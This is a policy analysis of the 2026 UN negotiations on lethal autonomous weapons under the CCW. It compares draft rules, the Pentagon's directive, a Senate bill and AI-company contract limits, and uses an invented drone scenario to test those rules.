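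Another resolution had won 163 votes by the end of October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote was presumably in the disarmament committee, which votes each autumn before the full Assembly. The Assembly does not appear to have voted again by 5 December.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The expert group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last day, Friday 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, extended the session and called the delegates back that evening to finish. They adopted by consensus a report that describes which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems and requires control and human judgement when armies use them. To reach agreement, the delegates removed several stronger provisions.

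A week later, delegates gave their reactions at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria found it well below expectations and complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. But it thought the text was good enough to start negotiations from, and Brazil and Mexico agreed. Panama doubted the group was worth keeping if it would only repeat ten years of discussion, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days at most if it continued on the old terms.

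### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to choose how. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and suggested that states voluntarily tell one another about their practice. Jurist reported that in November the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

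Existing international law already applies to autonomous weapons. An army that sends a drone to kill everyone in a market commits a war crime with or without a new treaty. But people can agree that a rule applies and disagree about what it requires. If two armies release the same drone over a town, one may think the duty to take precautions requires somebody to watch the video and call the drone off when necessary, while the other thinks it did enough by testing the software beforehand, and both can claim to obey the law. In a joint appeal in 2023, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross gave this kind of disagreement as a reason for new rules and asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

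Road law similarly requires every driver to take due care on every road, but countries also set speed limits because drivers disagree about how fast a careful driver would go. Russia's proposal resembles letting each driver choose her own limit.

A rule about human control can be badly chosen, just as a speed limit can. One written in 2026 might one day forbid a machine that would protect civilians better than any soldier. India similarly warned against stigmatising a technology that is still developing. These concerns are a good reason to write the rules carefully and revise them, but they give little reason to have no rules.

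Just before the experts adopted their report, the delegate of Turkey, which exports armed drones, said that the report's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript. In Turkey's view, they also don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads the word "must" throughout the text as restating the obligations each state already has. Because Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the sentence about reviewing weapons would then require less of Turkey than of Austria. Turkey added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

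Turkey's statement does not bind anyone else, but it shows that states may agree on wording without agreeing on what it requires. If Turkey's reading is right, the passage on control adds nothing to what the law already required of an officer. If Austria wants the passage to require more, it needs a binding text that is specific enough to rule out Turkey's reading.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to open treaty negotiations. Austria argued mainly that humans must stay in control and that, without common rules, each country would develop its own interpretation. Most of the seven have little to lose from a treaty because they are not major producers of these weapons. That explains some of their enthusiasm, just as Turkey's exports may explain some of its reluctance, but it does not make their arguments wrong.

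The Red Cross is worried about the people using autonomous weapons as well as their victims. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. An officer who doesn't know this can hardly weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross repeated their joint appeal in August 2026. They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. Their claim is a moral one, like Pfaff's, and existing law does not clearly contain it, so people who accept it need new law even if states fully obey existing law.

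### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to review the convention and decide what to do with the experts' report. Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the delegates spent the week in informal talks. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in an interview for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that they never adopted an agenda.

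The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf said they had avoided the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

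The states will not decide until the group has drafted the instrument whether it will be legally binding. The group is then to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that it contained no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is some reason for optimism, because the new mandate should produce a whole instrument by a fixed date, whereas the old one produced a set of elements. But the parties left themselves free to make that instrument non-binding.

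### How consensus shapes the result

Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, which gives the most power to those that mind failure least. A state that is content without new rules can reject each draft until the text requires almost nothing of it. The others can refuse to accept the weak version, but then they have no agreement at all.

Russia is in a similar position, since it thinks existing law is enough. Austria's only threat was to reject the experts' report. Rejecting it would have destroyed three years of work that Austria valued more than Russia did, so Austria accepted a text it considered weak.

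Requiring consensus does not always prevent agreement. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to depend on them. Armies are much less willing to give up drones than they were to give up blinding lasers. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, says drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. People still pilot most of those drones, but software that finds targets by itself keeps a drone useful when the enemy jams its radio link.

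The consensus rule also has an advantage. Russia, the United States, China and India all belong to the CCW, so any binding agreement reached there would have been accepted by the countries whose weapons matter most.

### A treaty made elsewhere

States have bypassed the CCW's consensus rule before. When its parties agreed only on weak limits for landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa, and they banned anti-personnel mines the next year. Norway led a similar process that banned cluster munitions in 2008. States can also turn to the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

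A treaty on autonomous weapons made in one of these ways could be much stricter, because reluctant states could not remove its main provisions. More than sixty UN members do not belong to the CCW, and they could help to write the new treaty. The treaty could also cover policing.

Moving the talks to another forum would probably lose the states that make and use the weapons. Russia, China, India and the United States never joined the landmine treaty. Singapore told the September meeting that a premature treaty would not be the "gold standard" if countries with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa wants a treaty but opposed moving the talks because it feared that having several forums would deepen the divisions between states.

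A treaty can influence countries that reject it. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, partly because so many of its allies had come to see them as unacceptable. But in 2024 it gave some to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Stigma would probably be even weaker for autonomous weapons. Anyone who digs up a mine can see what it is, but outsiders may not know whether a drone that can switch modes chose its own target, which is Baker's problem again.

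Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. A single state could then no longer prevent negotiations, but it could probably still block the result, because the article requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

Rauf expects the states most committed to a treaty to see what the next two years produce before deciding whether to leave the Geneva talks. Their willingness to leave could improve their bargaining position, because a state that blocks agreement has nothing to fear from failed talks unless the others are ready to write a treaty without it and publicly blame it for the failure.

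## Rules that would keep weapons under human control

The expert group in Geneva has until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, and it already has a draft to build on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, dates from 18 December 2025. The group adopted a weaker version in September 2026. Shortly before that, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had proposed additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. None of these texts binds any state. They differ most on these points:

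| | December 2025 draft | What changed by September 2026 | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Military objects only | Restriction gone by July | No human targets, and only objects that are military by nature |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Deleted | No proposal |
| Predictability | Users can anticipate the weapon's effects | July draft also required predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability; all four deleted in September | Keep the July wording |
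| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain if nobody could use the weapon lawfully | Deleted | Ban the development of weapons that target people |
| Law that control must serve | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only | No proposal |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

### Which weapons count

Some human always chooses what kinds of thing a weapon may attack. If that choice meant the weapon no longer counted as autonomous, an army could escape all the rules. The December draft prevents this by covering such weapons even if the operator set the target's characteristics beforehand.

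This serves the relation premise, since choosing a description is not the same as considering the person who fits it. A shopkeeper who tells a guard to throw out anyone wearing a hood has not made a decision about the boy who put his hood up because it was raining. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) says that after the last human decision, sensors determine exactly what the weapon strikes, when and where.

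The September definition covers any system that can carry out a deadly attack without an operator's intervention. In a statement that the United Nations transcribed, the group's chair said that whether the definition covers a system depends on what the system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore be covered even if its makers expected people to fly it by remote control.

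The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that the attack's planners have identified. A drone still counts as autonomous if an officer authorises it to attack any tank in a valley, but apparently not if she has picked out six tanks on a ridge and the drone only chooses which to hit first. The distinction is sensible because in the second case she knows what she is attacking, but armies will be tempted to call an entire enemy brigade a specific group.

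Some critics find the definition too broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording covers components "operating together", which could include any sensor in a network that might help find a target. States might then have to review equipment that nobody considers a weapon.

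The definition is also too narrow, which matters more here. An analyst who approves a target after a few seconds counts as having intervened, so the definition excludes the software that recommended the target. A human approved the strike on the school in Minab, so rules based on this definition would not have covered the strike even if AI had recommended the target. The December draft's instruction that states reduce automation bias applies only to autonomous weapons.

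### Weapons that fire at people

The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that fire because of "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty. The proposal also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, so an army couldn't avoid the ban by claiming that its drone attacks rifles rather than the people carrying them.

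This is the rule closest to Pfaff's conclusion about killing, but the ICRC mainly gives other reasons for it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, for example by attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that criminals and terrorists would get the weapons. The first reason would weaken if machines became very good at recognising surrender, but the relation premise would still support the ban.

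The premise also creates a difficulty for the ban, which would allow a drone to destroy a tank with four people inside. If a soldier is wronged when a machine kills him without anyone having considered him, the tank's crew are presumably wronged too. The best reply is that the crew can climb out, after which they no longer fit the drone's target profile and it should not attack them. A soldier on foot can drop his rifle, but he would still fit the profile of a drone that targets people. The ban therefore leaves people some way to save themselves, although it still allows a machine to kill the crew without anyone having considered them.

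A second proposed rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are unlikely to change their use, whereas a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries troops may be taking children to school by the time a drone finds it. The December draft included a similar rule limiting targets to "military objects", but it said only that states *should* adopt it.

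The main objection to both rules is that they would forbid a machine even if it protected civilians better than soldiers do. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody has shown such a machine exists, and that states could amend the treaty if somebody did.

Neither rule was in the July draft. Human Rights Watch's summary of the September text mentions restrictions on systems that can't comply with humanitarian law, but no ban on those that target people.

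### Limits on targets, area, time and strikes

The December draft requires the people responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects. It suggests limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon may carry out by itself. The first three limits make it more likely that what the commander knew when she released the weapon is still true when it fires. A road she has just seen empty will probably still be empty in two minutes, but not in six hours. The limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if she or the machine is wrong.

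The draft gives no figures for these limits, which makes them weak. An army could comply by limiting a drone to six weeks over an entire province. States can reasonably reply that no single figure would suit both a desert and a city, or both a ship's gun and a drone.

But the CCW's own rules on landmines show that diplomats can agree on numbers. Since 1996 they have required that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that deactivates them, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Negotiators could similarly set a maximum flight time for each type of weapon and require a new human decision to extend it.

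The September text still specifies how people should exercise control, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks at a later meeting. Human Rights Watch does not list these limits among the deletions.

### Changing the mission and ending it

If a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks and it starts attacking lorries, no person has decided to attack lorries. The December draft therefore requires states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during flight. This rule follows from the agency premise, because a machine that is not a moral agent has no authority to give itself new targets.

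But some changes are harmless or even desirable, such as flying around a storm. Turkey told the group in September that it understands the corresponding paragraph to allow autonomous functions that a human authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is mostly harmless, but self-protection may not be if it means firing back. A drone that a commander sent to attack tanks could then target a farmer who shot at it over his house because he was afraid for his family.

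A better rule would let a machine hold its fire for reasons nobody had listed, for example because a child had climbed onto a tank, but never let it add a target. Pfaff worried that machines would consider only reasons to harm people, and this rule would at least stop them from finding new reasons to harm people.

The December draft also says that people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon should be able to destroy or deactivate itself. If people can deactivate it, they can still respond to a surrender or change their minds, which preserves some of the room for mercy that Leveringhaus feared losing. But the "and/or" means that a drone nobody can recall would also comply if it destroyed itself after an hour. That would protect people who came across it later, but not someone who surrendered within the hour.

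An enemy can jam the radio link that carries the order to stop an attack, or imitate the order, so armies have a practical reason to want drones that don't depend on it. A reasonable compromise would be to require drones to stop attacking whenever they lose contact. Armies that buy autonomous drones because the drones keep working when jammed would dislike this rule, since it would take away that advantage.

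### Prediction, explanation and testing

The July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" without agreeing on it, and most national policies on military AI avoid the word.

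One reason may be that people can mean different things by "predictable". We can predict that about half of 1,000 coin tosses will be heads, but not how any one toss will land. Similarly, an army may know that 2% of a drone's attacks will hit the wrong target without knowing which ones. This kind of prediction helps a commander compare the drone with artillery, but it doesn't help her consider the particular people the drone will kill.

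Explainability means that people can find out why the weapon did what it did, and traceability usually means that they can reconstruct the steps that led to it. Both matter most after an attack. If a drone kills a shopkeeper, her family can reasonably ask why, and telling them that the system is right 98% of the time doesn't answer the question. But there may be no clear explanation for a particular choice made by a very accurate neural network, so a strict rule could force armies to use a less accurate system that is easier to explain. Civilians would probably prefer the accurate one. This is a reason to require good records even where a full explanation is impossible, but the September text dropped traceability as well as explainability.

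A smaller change in wording may also matter. The December draft said states should use testing and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair changed a similar paragraph on 3 September because understanding is hard to ensure. The new version required only that people *can* understand the weapon. A commander who could understand her weapon's manual but hasn't read it would meet that requirement, yet she would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition because she doesn't understand the weapon.

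The December draft also calls for realistic testing and for a new review whenever a change significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. That could happen often, because an army can update software overnight. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) call for continuous legal review of weapons that change in important ways. They also find that the September text puts few direct obligations on the companies that build these weapons.

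Deleting all references to design and development makes that gap worse. A company could build a weapon that nobody can recall, and the rules would apply only once an army used it. The chair had already removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, explaining that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers would pass weapons on. Stopping the sale of a dangerous drone is much easier than controlling everyone who later owns one.

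### Who answers for the weapon

All the texts assume that machines can't be responsible. The December draft states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. These provisions express in legal terms the premise that machines are not moral agents. The draft also requires a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations that apply when the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

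A chain of command helps with Sparrow's responsibility gap, because somebody has to answer for each attack. It does much less to address the relation premise, since the minister who accepted the blame for deaths she had never considered would comply with most of these provisions. The objection is that states may treat accepting responsibility after an attack as a substitute for making a decision beforehand.

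The same paragraph of the December draft required "due regard for ethical considerations", the phrase that the group deleted in September. The phrase was vague, and a government could have met the requirement by doing very little. But it was one of the few parts of the draft that recognised that an attack could be lawful and still wrong, as Pfaff, Asaro and Heyns believe of killing by machine. Without it, the text doesn't require an officer to consider anything beyond whether an attack is legal.

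The phrase about control may have changed too. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the chair and Turkey later both spoke of control and human judgement. If the adopted text uses that order, it no longer clearly requires the control to be human. Human Rights Watch still reads it as requiring human control, and a future instrument could remove any doubt by putting "human" before both nouns.

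### Police

None of these rules would directly limit the police, because the CCW covers only armed conflict. The September text slightly widened this gap by dropping the reference to international law in general, which includes human rights law. The Red Cross warns that police forces might also use weapons built to target people in war, and says this would probably be incompatible with human rights law. Its proposed ban on developing such weapons would therefore also protect people, at least indirectly, from police use of them.

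In July 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers and then hidden in a college building. An officer decided to kill this particular man after hours of negotiation, so the robot wasn't an autonomous weapon and the killing could satisfy the relation premise. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots in this way, but reversed their decision a week later after protests.

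A sensible rule for the police would forbid autonomous weapons against people and allow remote-controlled ones only in the rare cases when an officer may lawfully kill. Armies say they need autonomy because enemies jam their radios and attack in large numbers, but a gunman facing the police can rarely do either. The main argument against the rule is that a machine might stop a mass shooting faster than an officer could. Such a machine would have to be extremely good at distinguishing the gunman from a student holding a phone, and even then it could use something less deadly than a bullet.

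### The Pentagon's directive and the Senate's draft

The United States opposes a treaty but has had its own rules since 2012. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

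The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people. Most must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before the military uses them. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

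The objection to "appropriate levels" is that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what it rules out. American officials have said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement about the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander who carefully sets the limits beforehand could therefore comply without considering any particular target. A defence secretary can also rewrite a directive without congressional approval.

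The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the rules into law. It finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its mission, and take manual control through fail-safes. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

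Most of this comes from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. A committee's draft becomes law only if both houses pass it and the president signs it. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) thought that the proposals in Congress still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

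The committee's draft is better than the directive because an inspector can check whether its requirements to "end the mission" and "keep records" are met. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

The draft's only absolute ban is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senators were evidently willing to reserve a decision for humans when a mistake could kill millions, but they didn't do so for a decision to kill one person. This fits a concern about catastrophic errors much better than a belief that humans must make every decision to kill.

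### What AI companies' contracts allow

Companies can also set limits when they sell AI to the military. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a January 2026 memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI and told officials to write contracts that permit "any lawful use". Such contracts wouldn't rule out autonomous weapons, because American law doesn't ban them.

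Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused these terms in February 2026. It wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from military work, and Anthropic sued.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the same time. Under the wording it published, the military may not use the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which the government does not regard as the same as control, so the clause may exclude very little.

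OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on devices such as drones. This may be the more useful limit, since a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre. Contracts can slow the use of AI in these weapons, but they are a poor substitute for law. A military that can't get what it wants from one company can go to another, or use a model whose weights anyone can download. The people whom a weapon might kill also can't enforce a contract between its maker and its user.

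### A drone over five square kilometres

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) collects realistic situations in which armies might use autonomous weapons, so that diplomats can test their rules. A similar, invented case shows how much the rules differ.

A commander releases an armed drone over five square kilometres of farmland for 30 minutes. On its first flight it may attack tanks, and on its second it may attack people carrying rifles. If the area is square, each side is

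√5 ≈ 2.2 km.

A person walking at 5 km/h covers 2.5 km in half an hour. A woman who was outside the area when the commander released the drone could therefore walk across it before the flight ended, without the commander knowing she was there.

The numbers below are invented, but the drone would probably make more mistakes on the second flight, because a shepherd with a gun resembles a fighter much more than a tractor resembles a tank.

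| | Tanks | People with rifles |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets in the area | 10 | 40 |
| Civilian vehicles or people in the area | 50 | 400 |
| Real targets the drone recognises | 95% | 95% |
| Civilians it mistakes for targets | 0.2% | 2% |
| Real targets it selects | 9.5 | 38 |
| Civilians it selects | 0.1 | 8 |
| Civilian share of everything it selects | 1% | 17% |

On the second flight, the drone wrongly selects only one civilian in fifty, but there are so many civilians that they make up about a sixth of its targets. If the commander sets no limit on strikes and the drone attacks everyone it selects, it will attack about eight civilians. If she limits it to three strikes, the expected number falls to 3 × 0.17, or about 0.5, even though the drone is no more accurate at selecting targets.

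Because tanks are military by nature, the first flight is acceptable under all three Geneva texts if the commander can anticipate its effects and sets suitable limits. The Pentagon's directive would allow it once the drone had passed the senior reviews. But nobody considers the tank crews individually, so the relation premise counts against it. The commander could address most of that concern by having someone watch the drone's video and call off an attack if a crew climbed out with their hands up.

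The second flight conflicts with the December draft's advice to attack only military objects. The Red Cross's ban would forbid it even if the drone never made a mistake. The September text apparently contains no specific rule against it, so a critic would have to rely on existing law. Because a sixth of the people selected are likely to be civilians, the critic would have a strong case that the drone can't distinguish them from fighters well enough. If its error rate fell to almost zero, that case would largely disappear, leaving only the moral objection. The directive would again leave the decision to senior reviewers.

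Suppose that on the first flight the drone hits a tank and the crew run for a ditch. The drone breaks the rule against changing its own mission if it starts attacking them without an order, but not if the commander sees them on a screen and radios new instructions to attack people. The rule ensures that a human chose the new kind of target, but it doesn't protect the crew from a bad choice. Humanitarian law might protect them, because some may be wounded or trying to surrender.

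### How anyone could tell that a human decided

Inspectors can count missiles and measure stocks of nerve gas, but if a drone could operate either on its own or by remote control, they can't tell from its wreckage whether a person approved its last attack.

The December draft leaves this problem to each state, which would have to investigate and report possible violations through its internal procedures. On 3 September the chair cut a paragraph to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Turkey added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. These worries are understandable, since an enemy that knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its tanks. But accommodating them means that a government accused of an unlawful attack would investigate itself.

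Records of attacks would help keep weapons under human control. In 2013 two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed that states keep a protected record of each attack, including evidence that a human had authorised it. A state could keep the record secret and give inspectors only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If anyone later changed even one letter of the record, the hash would no longer match. Inspectors investigating an attack could then ask for the original and check that nobody had altered it.

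A hash can't show that the record was true in the first place, or that the person who approved the target was paying attention. Inspectors could look for evidence of attention in the pace of approvals. If ten analysts approved 1,000 targets in an hour, they spent an average of 36 seconds on each, which is too short for careful consideration, whatever the written policy says. A slower pace would prove less, because an analyst can spend ten minutes on a file without thinking about it.

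Armies could also test analysts by slipping wrong recommendations into their work, much as airports test luggage screeners, and let inspectors see how many the analysts catch. A government might agree to publish that figure because doing so would not reveal how its software works.

Investigators can sometimes find evidence on the battlefield too. If a drone turned to follow a moving car while jamming had cut every link to its operator, an investigator could conclude that the drone was steering itself, though the operator might have picked out the car before losing contact. It is harder to prove that a human made the decision, because a working radio link shows only that a human could have made it.
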